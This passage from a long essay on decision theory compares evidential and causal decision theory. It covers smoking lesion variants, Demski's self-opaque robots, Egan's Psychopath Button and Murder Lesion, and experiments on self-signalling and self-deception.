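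This distinction carries over to a lesion that affects the rule. No one examines a townswoman's reasoning to determine whether she will get cancer. A person who cares about this difference can smoke and still take one box, so Neal cannot use the lesion to argue such people into two-boxing. FDT appears to make the same distinction, since the lesion influences which procedure she runs but does not depend on that procedure's output. (How the distinction applies is less clear when a predictor looks only for a "two-boxing gene", as in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*.) The distinction is irrelevant to a follower of EDT, because her theory takes no account of whether anything responds to her disposition.

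### Paying for a test

Neal's second argument is about a test for the lesion. Suppose the townswoman can pay a small sum to find out whether she has it, and knowing is valuable to her only for its effect on her choice. Under CDT she should not pay, since she should smoke whatever the result. Under EDT, Neal says, it seems she should pay and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational.

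Whether EDT recommends paying for the test depends on who else would take it. Causal reasoners would not pay, so paying is a sign that she reasons evidentially, and only 10% of evidential reasoners in the town have the lesion. Smoking after she gets the result gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Paying and then smoking is therefore worth 0.1 × (−99) + 0.9 × 1 = −9, minus the fee. That beats abstaining, at −10, if the fee is less than one point, the value of the pleasure she gets from smoking. If the test is free and everyone in town takes it, half of those who take it have the lesion. Testing and then smoking is then worth −49, so under EDT she should decline the test and abstain.

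The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument about a genetic test in Newcomb's problem, and Ahmed has answered it. The agent's act is a symptom of the state she cares about only before the test. Ahmed holds that deciding before the test and deciding after it are different problems, and that different acts can be rational in them. Assuming that the change in evidence doesn't matter would beg the question against EDT.

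That is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency. She would abstain without the test and will smoke with it, so the result matters from her point of view. But she has still paid for a test before doing something she could have done for free, and neither the fee nor the result has changed her health. This is a consequence of EDT, even if its defenders can explain it.

### If everyone reasoned in the same way

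Yudkowsky and Soares objected that in the original smoking lesion problem, nobody would smoke if everyone followed EDT, so the correlation would vanish. The objection is stronger here. When a lesion works through desire, people with the same rule can still act differently because they want different things. In Neal's town everyone wants the same thing, so a shared rule would lead everyone to the same act. They would all abstain under EDT or all smoke under CDT. Either way, the survey would include only one kind of person, and the statistics given to the agent could not exist.

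Schwarz suggests that, ideally, the story in such examples should remain possible if EDT is the correct theory of rationality and the agent believes that she is rational. His case Smoking Lesion 2 seems to meet this standard. The gene produces so strong a desire to smoke that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. Carriers who follow EDT therefore smoke. The agent is not a carrier but doesn't know it, and she prefers health. Smoking would be terrible news for her, so EDT recommends that she abstain. Everyone in this story can follow EDT without destroying the correlation between the gene and smoking, because carriers and non-carriers have different desires.

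Neal's version can't meet the standard, because he gives everyone the same desires. It needs people who disagree about how to decide, but so does Newcomb's problem. Neal notes that perfectly rational participants in Newcomb's problem would all make the same choice, which would be trivial to predict. A one-boxer who dismisses the rule-affecting lesion on the ground that a rational population could not produce the statistics would have to dismiss Newcomb's problem for the same reason. The objection also rests on a confusion between advice to one person and advice to a whole population. A townswoman who lives among 1,000 causal reasoners and 999 evidential ones has real statistics to consider, even if they would disappear in a town where everyone followed the advice given to her.

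A more serious difficulty is that she may be able to discover her own rule before she acts. Neal says that no informative "tickle" precedes her decision, and he allows that people may use their rules unconsciously. But the interviewers in his story found out what people believed and wanted, and they could presumably also have asked why people did or didn't smoke. Many abstainers would have answered that smoking was a bad sign. A townswoman could ask herself the same question.

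Suppose she realises that she reasons evidentially. Her probability of having the lesion falls to 10%. If the few evidential reasoners who smoke anyway do so for reasons unrelated to the lesion, it stays at 10% whether she smokes or not. Under EDT, smoking is now worth −9 and abstaining −10, so she should smoke. If every evidential reasoner in the town went through these steps, everyone would smoke, the correlation would vanish again, and the theories would agree.

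This is the tickle defence again, with the rule in place of the craving. Ahmed's other argument is that abstaining *because smoking is bad news* shows only how the agent reasons, not whether she has the gene. That argument fails in Neal's town, where how she reasons is evidence about whether she has the gene. The tickle defence instead requires her to identify her rule while both options are still open. The case still tests EDT for people who cannot do that, who are probably the majority, since few people outside philosophy could say which rule they use.

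### Whether the statistics apply to her

All the calculations for the town use a percentage from a survey as the agent's own probability. That percentage may not apply to her, and the same is true of the predictor's record in Newcomb's problem. Eells called beliefs about a person picked at random from the population Type-A beliefs, and beliefs about the particular person who is deciding Type-B beliefs. The question of which group's frequencies she should apply to herself is called the reference class problem.

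*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, an online essay, gives an example of how this can go wrong. A farmer hopes that it has rained on her crops. Her lawn is more likely to be wet if it has rained, and turning on the sprinklers will also make it wet. According to a standard criticism of EDT, the theory implies that she should turn them on, even though they don't reach the crops.

If it rains on 20 of every 100 days, and the lawn is wet on those 20 and on 5 others, then the chance that it has rained on a day when the lawn is wet is 80%. But the farmer also knows that she has just turned on the sprinklers, and if she did so without looking at the weather, the chance of rain is still 20%. Under EDT, she should use the 20% figure. The criticism relies on the 80% figure, which doesn't apply to her lawn because it comes from data about lawns that got wet in the usual ways.

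Perhaps smokers can make a similar claim. Most people in a real survey started smoking because their friends did, or stopped because a doctor told them to. Someone who decides by working out conditional probabilities is deciding in an unusual way, so she may learn little about herself from the figures for other people. This doubt is reasonable in Fred's case, because the story doesn't include how the people in his statistics made up their minds.

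Setting one's own case aside is much harder in Neal's history. The people in his statistics all knew, or thought they knew, that smoking was a sign of cancer but not a cause, and they chose with that in mind. Those who abstained did so because they treated the correlation as a reason. A townswoman who is about to abstain for that reason belongs among them. Unlike the farmer, she can't set her own case aside by explaining how her act came about, since the explanation would include the reasoning that the lesion influences.

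The match weakens if she goes further than her neighbours did. The early abstainers did not know that any lesion affected how they reasoned. If she knows this, identifies her rule and reconsiders, she does something few people in the survey did. The lesion might also influence who reconsiders in this way, or what they conclude. Carriers who reason evidentially might be quicker to talk themselves back into smoking, for instance, and then her change of mind would be bad news after all. The survey doesn't show whether this happens, so her probability would have to come from a theory of what the lesion does to people's thinking, and Neal's story doesn't include one that detailed.

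### Arguing from verdicts to rules

Neal's wider plan is to start with the lesion that affects desire, where nearly everyone agrees that one should smoke, and to extend the causal intuition to the lesion that affects the rule and then to Newcomb's problem. Defending a decision theory this way faces a general objection. If someone should smoke, the reasons for smoking outweigh the reasons against it, and the verdict can support a theory only through those reasons. If they are good, we can appeal to them directly, and if we can't find any, a strong feeling that the person should smoke doesn't replace them.

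Many philosophers would reject the objection. They favour reflective equilibrium, a method in which one adjusts general principles and verdicts about cases until they fit together, and neither always has to give way. A firm verdict may also reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. But we normally trust such hunches when people have had many chances to check them. Nobody has had any practice with lesions that alter decision rules, so there is little reason to treat a hunch about them as expert judgement.

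The objection does weaken the step from the first lesion case to the second. Causal and evidential theorists agree that one should smoke when a craving already reveals the lesion, but they have different reasons, and their agreement does not show which reason should carry over to the second case.

Neal does give a reason that doesn't depend on the verdict, however. He argues that the townswoman should smoke if she knows she has the lesion and should smoke if she knows she doesn't, so she should also smoke when she doesn't know. This is the dominance argument for two-boxing, applied to smoking. It rests on the sure-thing principle, which many people find convincing before they have heard of any lesion case. Followers of EDT can again compare it to the student's argument for not studying, but they then have to explain why the comparison holds, given that studying can influence the exam result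 and smoking can't influence the lesion.

One-boxers are open to the same objection about method. Someone who is sure she should take one box, and adopts a new account of what an agent is because it supports that answer, has also chosen her theory to fit her verdict. She would need reasons for the account that still seemed good to her if it implied she should take both boxes.

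## Agents that cannot see their own preferences

The tickle defence works only if the agent can notice the craving, or the rule, through which a hidden cause influences her act. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski describes agents that can notice neither. He suspected that decision theory could do without causal reasoning. He also thought the original smoking lesion problem was a poor argument for such reasoning, because a population that followed EDT would never produce the statistics in the problem. So he tried to build a version that would survive this objection.

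Demski's agents are robots with two parts. One part models the world and assigns probabilities. The other holds the robot's utility function and uses those probabilities to work out which act is best. The first part has no access to the utility function and can't watch the calculation. The robot therefore acts on its preferences without knowing what they are, and can learn about them only from what it does. Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent, but he thinks it is a fair extrapolation from the AI systems of the time and a tolerable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

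### The smoking robots

Half of the robots love smoking, which is worth +10 to them. The other half are indifferent to it, so smoking is worth −1 to them because it costs money. Destruction is worth −100 to every robot. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys exactly the robots on it, whether or not they smoke. The robots know all this but cannot see the list.

| | If the hunter destroys it | If the hunter spares it |
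|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Indifferent robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Indifferent robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

Every robot also occasionally picks an act at random, so even a robot with no reason to smoke does so with some tiny probability e. This guarantees that the statistics always include some smokers.

Suppose the robots follow EDT. If they all smoked only by accident, half the smokers would be smoke-lovers. For a smoke-lover, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and refraining −50, so the smoke-lovers would start smoking on purpose. But if they all did that, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be on the list. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and refraining about 0, so the smoke-lovers would stop.

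The stable pattern lies in between. Let smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the indifferent robots, who smoke at the rate e. The share of smoke-lovers among smokers is then k/(k + 1), and to a smoke-lover smoking is worth

−90 × k/(k + 1) + 10 × 1/(k + 1) = 10 − 100 × k/(k + 1).

Because e is tiny, nearly all robots refrain, about half of those that refrain are smoke-lovers, and refraining is worth −50. The two values are equal when k/(k + 1) = 0.6, which gives k = 1.5. In a population of a million robots with an error rate of one in a thousand, 500 indifferent robots smoke and so do 750 smoke-lovers. The other 499,250 smoke-lovers go without. (Demski supposes that slight noise in the robots' calculations keeps them at this balance.)

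One reader worked out the equilibrium for other mixtures and checked it with a simulation. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers and n is below 0.9, then k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²). Above 0.9, even a robot that refrains must expect the worst, so smoke-lovers instead smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, which is about 53% when they make up 95% of the population.

Under CDT, a robot uses the same 50% chance of destruction for both acts. For a smoke-lover, smoking then has an expected value of −40 and refraining −50, so it smokes. All smoke-lovers are destroyed whatever they do, but those that follow CDT end with −90 and nearly all of those that follow EDT end with −100. EDT robots therefore can't defend their choice by citing better outcomes, as one-boxers can in Newcomb's problem. Even if all the robots follow EDT, smoking is still correlated with destruction, at 60% against 50%, so nobody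 can dismiss the case on the ground that such a population could not exist.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Some problems for EDT disappear if the agent decides how it will act before it receives any evidence. Demski calls this *updateless* choice. As soon as the agent comes into existence, it picks a policy covering every situation it might meet, and then keeps to it. He had considered a blackmail problem the best argument against EDT until he saw that an updateless EDT agent handles it well.

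This works by returning the agent to a time when it knew less, but the robots have no such time. A robot's world-model has no more information about the robot's tastes on the day it chooses than on its first day. Even for a new robot that loves smoking, adopting a policy of always smoking would be the same bad news as smoking.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested a more flexible policy in which each robot could hand its decisions to a successor that follows CDT and can consult the robot's real utility function. The reply was that an indifferent robot would not want this. For all it knows, it loves smoking, so it expects the successor to smoke in half the cases, and by its own hidden utility function smoking is a waste of money. It would rather write indifference to smoking into the successor by hand. But it could infer its tastes from doing so, so the same difficulty arises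 at an earlier choice.

### Treutlein's reversed payoffs

Johannes Treutlein answered Demski by giving the same robots different payoffs, under which they do not care whether they live or die. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure but later makes it so ill that it loses 100, unless the hunter kills it first.

| | If the hunter destroys it | If the hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
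| Smoke-lover refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Other robot refrains | 0 | 0 |

Under CDT, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 to a smoke-lover, so it refrains. But the hunter will destroy every smoke-lover, and each would have gained 10 by smoking. Under EDT, the robot reasons that robots of the other kind never have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover. In that case the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill, so smoking is worth about +10. The robot therefore smokes, which is the right choice.

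The figure of +10 depends on what the other smoke-lovers do. If every robot smoked only by accident, half of the smokers would be smoke-lovers, the value of smoking under EDT would also be −40, and no robot would have a reason to start. Smoking is better than refraining under EDT only if more than 90% of smokers are smoke-lovers. The good result is therefore possible but not guaranteed under EDT, and impossible under CDT.

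Treutlein attributes the problem to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations, not to how either theory treats causes. Each term multiplies the probability of having a certain taste by a utility. In the term for not being a smoke-lover, a smoke-lover uses the probability that it has the other taste but calculates the utility with its own. The −90 in the table is the utility of a smoke-lover that the hunter spares, and no such robot exists. A robot gets information about itself indirectly from its own act because it treats its taste as unknown in the probability but uses that taste to calculate the utility.

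Treutlein's consistent alternative is to calculate each term with the utility function the robot would have in the case that term describes. Both kinds of robot then do the same calculation, so a robot learns nothing about its tastes from how it acts, and EDT and CDT agree. With Demski's payoffs, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining −50, so every robot smokes, including those that get nothing from it. With Treutlein's payoffs, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and every robot refrains. This removes the inconsistency, but a robot's own tastes no longer influence what it does.

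Another commenter defended CDT by retelling Treutlein's case as a story about a kingdom of good and evil people who do not know which they are. An enchanted sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, worth 10 to her, and gives an evil person lifelong itching, worth −100. A good woman who believes that most people are evil might infer that she is good from a warm feeling at the thought of heroism, but the commenter calls this "side-channel information", which the problem does not supply. If nobody can introspect, the commenter finds it intuitively right for her to leave the sword alone.

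The story makes caution look sensible, although by these numbers she should refuse the sword unless more than 90% of people are good, not just most. It works less well as an answer to Treutlein. Evil people gain nothing from the sword and risk the itching, so they refuse it, and everybody can work that out from the payoffs. If good people generally take it, then taking it shows that a person is good, even without the warm feeling. The woman lacks this evidence that she is good until she has chosen. The two theories have long disagreed about whether she may use such evidence before then, and in this case using it would help her.

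Demski called the counterexample excellent and looked for a rule to handle both sets of payoffs. He proposed comparing each act with its alternative, using the probabilities of someone who has just learned that she is doing that act. The *gain* of smoking is the value of smoking minus the value of refraining, both calculated with a smoker's probabilities. The gain of refraining is the value of refraining minus the value of smoking, calculated with a refrainer's probabilities. In the original case, a smoke-lover's gain is +10 for smoking and −10 for refraining, so it smokes. Demski thought the rule gave the right answer in the other case too.

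Treutlein checked the arithmetic. With his payoffs, smoking gains 10 if smokers are smoke-lovers, and refraining gains 90 − 100 × q, where q is the probability that a robot that refrains is a smoke-lover. Refraining is better whenever q is below 0.8, and in an evenly mixed population q is at most 0.5, so the smoke-lover still refrains. Demski agreed that the repair achieved less than he had thought. Treutlein had noticed that the repair resembles a theory in Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. Wedgwood designed that theory to stay as close as possible to CDT while dealing with some well-known counterexamples by the philosopher Andy Egan.

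### Acts that reveal what they will do

Treutlein's smoke-lovers would learn from smoking that it was good for them, whereas in Egan's cases the act is evidence that it will do harm. One of these cases, the Psychopath Button, appears in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005), a draft of an article published in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live among them than die. He is confident that he is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

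In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz assigns a value of 10 to pressing if Paul is not a psychopath, −90 to pressing if he is, and 0 to doing nothing. Suppose Paul puts his chance of being a psychopath at 5%. Under CDT, pressing seems to be worth 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5, so he should press. Under EDT, he uses his probability of being a psychopath *if he presses*, which is close to 1, so he should not press.

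Pressing the button would not turn Paul into a psychopath, just as smoking would not give Fred the gene. But Fred gained a point of pleasure from smoking whether or not he had the gene, while Paul's character determines whether pressing the button improves his world or kills him. So there is no dominance argument for pressing, and a causal theorist has good reason to want to know what sort of person Paul is.

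Egan's other case, the Murder Lesion, has the same structure. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She has trained well and expects to hit him, but a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who attempt murder by shooting miss. Missing would be very bad for her, because Alfred would find out.

*Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) makes Alfred a despot and gives the case exact figures. A fifth of the population have the lesion. Of these, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Hitting is worth 10, missing −30 and refraining 0. Out of 1,000 people, 160 with the lesion and 80 without it shoot, so two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion. If the agent takes the probability that she has the lesion to be the initial 20%, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 ×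 10 = 2. If she uses the two-thirds figure for people who shoot, it is worth about −17.

Egan thinks it is irrational to press the button or to shoot, because in each case the agent is confident that her act would cause the worse outcome. He concedes that some people lack this intuition about the Murder Lesion, but reports that nearly everyone has it about the button. *Egan and Agents*, a later article, describes informal polls of philosophers without training in decision theory that strongly support him. Egan does not return to EDT, which he thinks the smoking lesion refutes, and says he wishes he had another theory to offer.

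### The causal theorists' replies

Joyce denies that, under CDT, anyone should shoot straight away. He compares Mary to a blackjack player who can look at her face-down card without penalty. She can calculate the odds before she looks, but it would be foolish to bet on them then. Joyce therefore adds a rule, Full Information, that an agent should act on a calculation only if it uses all the freely available evidence about what the acts would cause.

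Mary gets such evidence from her own deliberation. She calculates that shooting is worth 2, which makes her more confident that she will shoot. Since shooting is a sign of the lesion, she raises her probability of having it, and the value of shooting drops. If it drops below zero, she becomes inclined to refrain, which suggests that she lacks the lesion, and shooting looks better again. The process settles only when her probability of having the lesion is 25%, because shooting and refraining are then equally good (0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0). Joyce concludes that either is permissible.

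Many people will still feel that shooting is wrong. Joyce suspects they are clinging to the status quo. He changes the story so that Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people, and lowers all the utilities by 10 to keep the differences the same. Some people are then much less comfortable with not shooting. This casts some doubt on the intuition about Mary, though Joyce offers no parallel test for the button, where the intuition is firmer.

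The agent may regret either choice. Once Mary has decided to shoot, she has reason to think she will miss, but once she has decided to refrain, she has reason to think she would have hit. Decision theorists call an act *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it, and neither of Mary's options is ratifiable. Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent never chooses an unratifiable act. Joyce replies that when no act is ratifiable, unratifiability cannot count decisively against any of them.

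Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks that even Joyce's extra rule is unnecessary. CDT evaluates acts by the agent's *current* beliefs, which change as she deliberates. Shooting is right by Mary's first beliefs, but refraining is right once she has thought further and suspects she has the lesion. In Armendt's view, Egan wrongly uses these later beliefs to condemn the advice CDT gave for the earlier ones. He adds that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping at the second moment, for no stated reason, when one more step would make shooting attractive again. Since thinking takes time, he recommends that people who recognise such a problem simply pick an option.

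There are other ways to defend CDT. *Intentions and instability* argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are her intentions rather than her bodily acts. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person is already at the resting point and performs a "mixed" act, a kind of internal lottery between the options. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases this view relies on calculating expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

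Schwarz similarly says that Paul should end up undecided, 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press. Paul's probability of being a psychopath is then 10%, and pressing is worth 0. Ahmed objects by adding a second button. It does the same as the first for a small fee, but non-psychopaths press it too. Pressing the second button is better than doing nothing. If Paul had to press one of the two, CDT would recommend the free one. So the free button must be better than doing nothing, and Paul should press it in Egan's case as well.

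Schwarz replies that an act's value can change when the alternatives do. A man who follows CDT and has to press one of the buttons becomes sure that he will press the free one, and therefore that he is a psychopath, so he expects −90. If he could also do nothing, he would never become so sure. If deliberation changes beliefs in this way, the reply is sound and Ahmed's chain of comparisons fails. Ahmed's own view, in *Smokers and psychos* (2010), is that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever case Newcomb problems already make against CDT.

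All the replies that follow Mary's or Paul's deliberation until it settles need an agent who can watch herself deliberate. Schwarz notes that an agent could conceivably learn what she will do only by observing her own behaviour. He doubts that ideally rational agents are like that, but Demski's robots are. A robot in Paul's position that followed CDT would start with a 5% credence that it is a psychopath, press the button, and have no reason to reconsider. It would not break Joyce's rule, which requires an agent to use evidence only if it is freely available, because the robot cannot get the evidence that its own preferences would provide.

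If the robots could read their own calculations, both smoking cases would be easy. In Treutlein's version, a smoke-lover would see that it values smoking at −40, whereas a robot of the other kind would value it at −100. From this it would know that it loved smoking and that the hunter would destroy it. Smoking would then be worth +10 under both CDT and EDT. In Demski's version, a smoke-lover would know that it was doomed whatever it did, and it would smoke under both theories.

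### Inputs that an agent cannot condition on

Demski makes a more general claim. An ideal agent could account for every input to its decision, including its utility function. Given those inputs, its act would provide no further evidence about anything the act does not cause, so CDT and EDT would recommend the same thing. Real agents often can't account for every input. EDT then goes wrong by treating the act as evidence about the missing inputs, and CDT corrects the mistake by ignoring what the act indicates about things it does not cause. Demski got the idea from an academic paper that he could no longer find, and he called it "at least plausible".

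People can easily exaggerate how much is hidden from an agent. A commenter imagined one that can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success is 50%, but the agent can first run a computation that lowers its payoff by 10 and changes its estimate to 1% or 99%. Computing first is worth 34.5 and trying blindly −450. The commenter thought that under EDT the agent would usually run the computation but sometimes try blindly. If it always computed first, finding itself trying would be evidence that the computation had returned 99%, and trying would then look worth 89. The reply was that an agent following EDT takes into account everything it knows, including that it has not run the computation. The commenter then conceded that the example rested on a confusion about which steps count as action and which as computation, but still thought it a good illustration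 of how badly designed an agent has to be before CDT and EDT recommend different actions.

Treutlein's payoffs are a more serious problem for the claim, because there the agent should infer the missing input from its act, and CDT rules out that inference too. In a follow-up post Demski accepted this and gave a more everyday example. An absent-minded football fan always forgets which team he supports, but when he buys a mug on impulse it is nearly always his own team's. He loves having the right mug and hates having a wrong one. Under EDT he should buy, because whichever mug he picks up is probably the right one. Under CDT he should not, because his choice doesn't count as evidence and, with several teams to choose from, each mug is more likely to be wrong than right. Demski concluded that EDT mistakes evidence for influence, and that CDT avoids this mistake but also discards useful evidence.

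Demski proposed that an agent should choose an act only if it has the best effects *given the evidence that she has chosen it*. This rule is close to ratifiability. Under it, Demski's smoke-lovers smoke. Treutlein's smoke-lovers may smoke or refrain, since each choice looks best to a robot that expects to make it, and the fan may buy any of the mugs or none. Demski had no satisfactory way to select among such choices. The rule also leaves Paul with no acceptable act, because each of his options looks worse once he has settled on it. Demski did not regard the rule as a final answer, but after considering it he thought CDT was less mistaken than he had come to believe.

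His later posts moved towards the view that the choice between the theories matters less than it seems. In *CDT=EDT?*, he says he has rejected all the arguments that once seemed to him to favour CDT, and has argued instead that the two theories coincide in the cases of primary interest. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) writes that the assumption of this argument he found hardest to accept is that when an agent randomises between its options, the randomising really does control what it does.

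## Experiments on acts that reveal an inborn trait

Demski's robots can learn what they like only by seeing what they do. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, reported putting people in a similar position by telling them that something they did would reveal which type of heart they were born with. They wanted to know whether people would choose an act because it was a sign of something good, even though the act could not cause it.

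### The cold-water test

Thirty-eight undergraduates believed they were taking part in a study of athletics. Each held a forearm in circulating cold water until the pain became unbearable, usually after 30 or 40 seconds. They then heard a short lecture about two types of heart, one that leads to illness and early death and one that goes with a long, healthy life. The lecturer told half of them that people with the healthy type can stand cold water for longer after exercise, and told the other half that such people can stand it for less time. The experimenters had made all this up. The subjects then rode an exercise bike for about a minute and put an arm back in the water.

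On average, the first group kept their arms in about 12 seconds longer than before, and the second group took theirs out about 8 seconds sooner. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, report that a majority of subjects shifted in the direction that meant good news, while Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, say the "vast majority" did. Because the two groups changed in opposite directions, neither the exercise nor a wish to look tough can explain the result.

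The type of heart is a common cause in this story, like Fred's gene. It influences both how long a person can bear the cold and how long she will live. Holding on for extra seconds does nothing for her heart, so under CDT it gains her no extra years. A careful follower of EDT would not have held on for the sake of her heart either, so we can't conclude from the subjects' behavior that they were following EDT.

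Suppose that among people who have never heard of the test, tolerance rises after exercise in half and falls in the other half. Of those whose tolerance rises, 80% have the healthy type of heart, compared with 30% of those whose tolerance falls. A woman who knows nothing else about her heart should put her chance of having the healthy type at 55%. If she holds out for ten more seconds because of the lecture, and could have done so with either type of heart, her chance is still 55%. The 80% figure comes from people who weren't trying to pass a test, so her result shouldn't reassure her.

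### What the subjects believed afterwards

Most of them apparently did overlook it. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology*, an online summary, 29 of the 38 later denied that they had deliberately changed how long they kept their arms in the water. The other nine admitted it, though many of them said the water had changed temperature, which it hadn't. About 60% of those who denied it thought they had the healthy heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it.

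This fits the tickle defence, since people who noticed their motive seldom took the result as good news. But the 20% is only two people out of nine, and two more people answering differently would have doubled it. The experimenters also didn't control who noticed. Subjects who found the second trial especially hard may have been both more aware of their effort and more worried about their hearts.

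Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the people who denied trying to shift their tolerance believed their own denial but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, grants that most of the denials were sincere but thinks the shift can be explained without the second belief. The subjects need only have wanted a healthy heart and thought that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one, since a desire can move someone who doesn't know it is doing so. Mele imagines a woman, Ann, who enrols at law school because she wants her parents to love her, while believing that she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer.

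Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that whatever made the subject keep her arm in the water longer on the second trial must have registered both how long she would naturally have kept it there and how long she actually did. That may be so, but a process in her brain could track the difference without her believing anything about it.

On either account, the sincere deniers had a motive that they couldn't take into account. This is awkward for Eells. They presumably knew that they wanted healthy hearts, but not that this desire was making them keep their arms in the water or take them out. Horwich had this kind of ignorance in mind when he objected that an agent may not know how her beliefs and desires produce her choice.

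### The voting study

Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment concerned voting, which nobody does without noticing. They asked 315 undergraduates to imagine an election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of student notes, participants were to imagine that they supported one of two parties with four million supporters each, and that there were also four million independents. Some participants read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the better turnout would win.

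One person's vote adds the same amount to the total in both stories, but in the second, a supporter can take her decision to vote as a sign that others like her will vote too, and therefore that her party will win. More participants said they would vote after reading the second story than after reading the first.

They were also more likely to think that their own decision would affect whether other supporters voted, which makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who believes that her voting will bring out other voters may be following CDT with a false belief about causes. A follower of EDT would treat her vote as a sign of other people's votes without supposing that she influences them. Prelec and Bodner call this kind of motivation "magical" because people feel that their own act makes others do the same. The participants were also answering a questionnaire about an imaginary election,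 and saying that one would vote takes no effort.

### Choices as interventions

Other experiments suggest that people usually reason about their choices much as CDT requires. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) start from the difference between observing something and intervening on it, as the farmer does when she turns on her sprinklers. They suggest that people deliberate by imagining such interventions in a simplified causal model.

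*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments on this idea. In the first two, participants read stories in which they had to make a choice, and they chose according to the causal structure of the story rather than the statistical relation between the acts and the outcomes. The other two showed that participants treated choices and interventions similarly. Someone in Fred's position who reasons this way will smoke.

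These findings support Neal's suspicion that people who say one should smoke in the lesion case are thinking about causes and not about whether the agent has noticed a craving. They don't show that people are right to think this way. A follower of EDT can accept all four results and reply that people often reason badly about probabilities too. Some philosophers also argue that a choice really is an intervention, but no survey of how people think could establish that. The cold-water test doesn't support EDT either, because most of the subjects denied having tried to get a good result and so weren't endorsing it as a reason to act.

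### Room for self-deception

Hagmayer and Sloman discuss self-deception as a case in which causal reasoning about choice goes wrong. Quattrone and Tversky had already suggested why it might go wrong in their cold-water experiment. Most people think they can't control their pain threshold, so a subject who lasted longer could easily believe she had not done it on purpose.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), turned this into a more general hypothesis. A person who wants a flattering diagnosis may intervene but treat her act as something she merely observed, but only if the situation is imprecise enough. The cold-water test was very imprecise because no one can say exactly when pain becomes unbearable, so a subject could attribute ten extra seconds to her heart.

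Sloman and colleagues tested the hypothesis in four dot-tracking experiments. They told participants to go as quickly as possible, although speed was also supposed to reveal something about the person. Participants deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it was precise.

If this is right, the cold-water result may not extend to the choices that decision theorists usually discuss. Fred can hardly regard lighting a cigarette as something that happened to him, and a person who leaves $1,000 on the table in Newcomb's problem knows that she has left it there. Someone who acts for the sake of the news in these cases has to do so knowingly.

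### When the news itself is the reward

Prelec and Bodner have a theory of why people seek signs that change nothing. They call an act *self-signalling* if a person does it to get good news about her character or prospects, whether or not it has any effect on them. In their model she maximises the sum of two quantities:

Total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility

Outcome utility comes from what the act brings about. Diagnostic utility is the pleasure or pain an agent gets from what she learns about herself by acting, and λ is the weight she gives it. Diagnostic utility can be large even when outcome utility is tiny. As Prelec and Bodner point out, someone who takes a dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking learns that he is a thief just as surely as if he had taken all the money.

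On this theory, holding on in the cold water could be the right choice under CDT. The extra seconds can't give a subject a healthy heart, but they may make her feel relieved, and she may think the relief worth the pain. An experimenter who sees only that she held on can't tell whether she confused a sign with a cause or wanted the relief.

She might not get the relief if she knew why she had held on. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec therefore distinguish two ways people might interpret their own acts. In the first, a person takes her act at face value, as if the wish for good news had not influenced it, and is reassured. In the second, she fully allows for that wish but may still have a reason to send herself the signal. For example, a doctoral student who has written nothing for years may not be reassured by hearing herself say that she will finish her thesis on time. But she would believe herself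 if she said that she would *not* finish it, so she keeps making the optimistic prediction to avoid the bad news.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested this theory on 85 students at Princeton, none of whom could read Korean. Each student first judged whether 100 Korean characters looked more male or more female, earning two cents whenever the answer matched the majority view of an earlier group. The students then went through the same characters in a new, random order. This time they guessed whether each character would be male or female before it appeared, then classified it when they saw it. A correct guess also earned two cents. They could only guess blindly, and classifying a character to fit the guess did not make the guess correct. In one group, the three students with the most accurate classifications won $40 each, and in the other group, the three with the most accurate guesses did.

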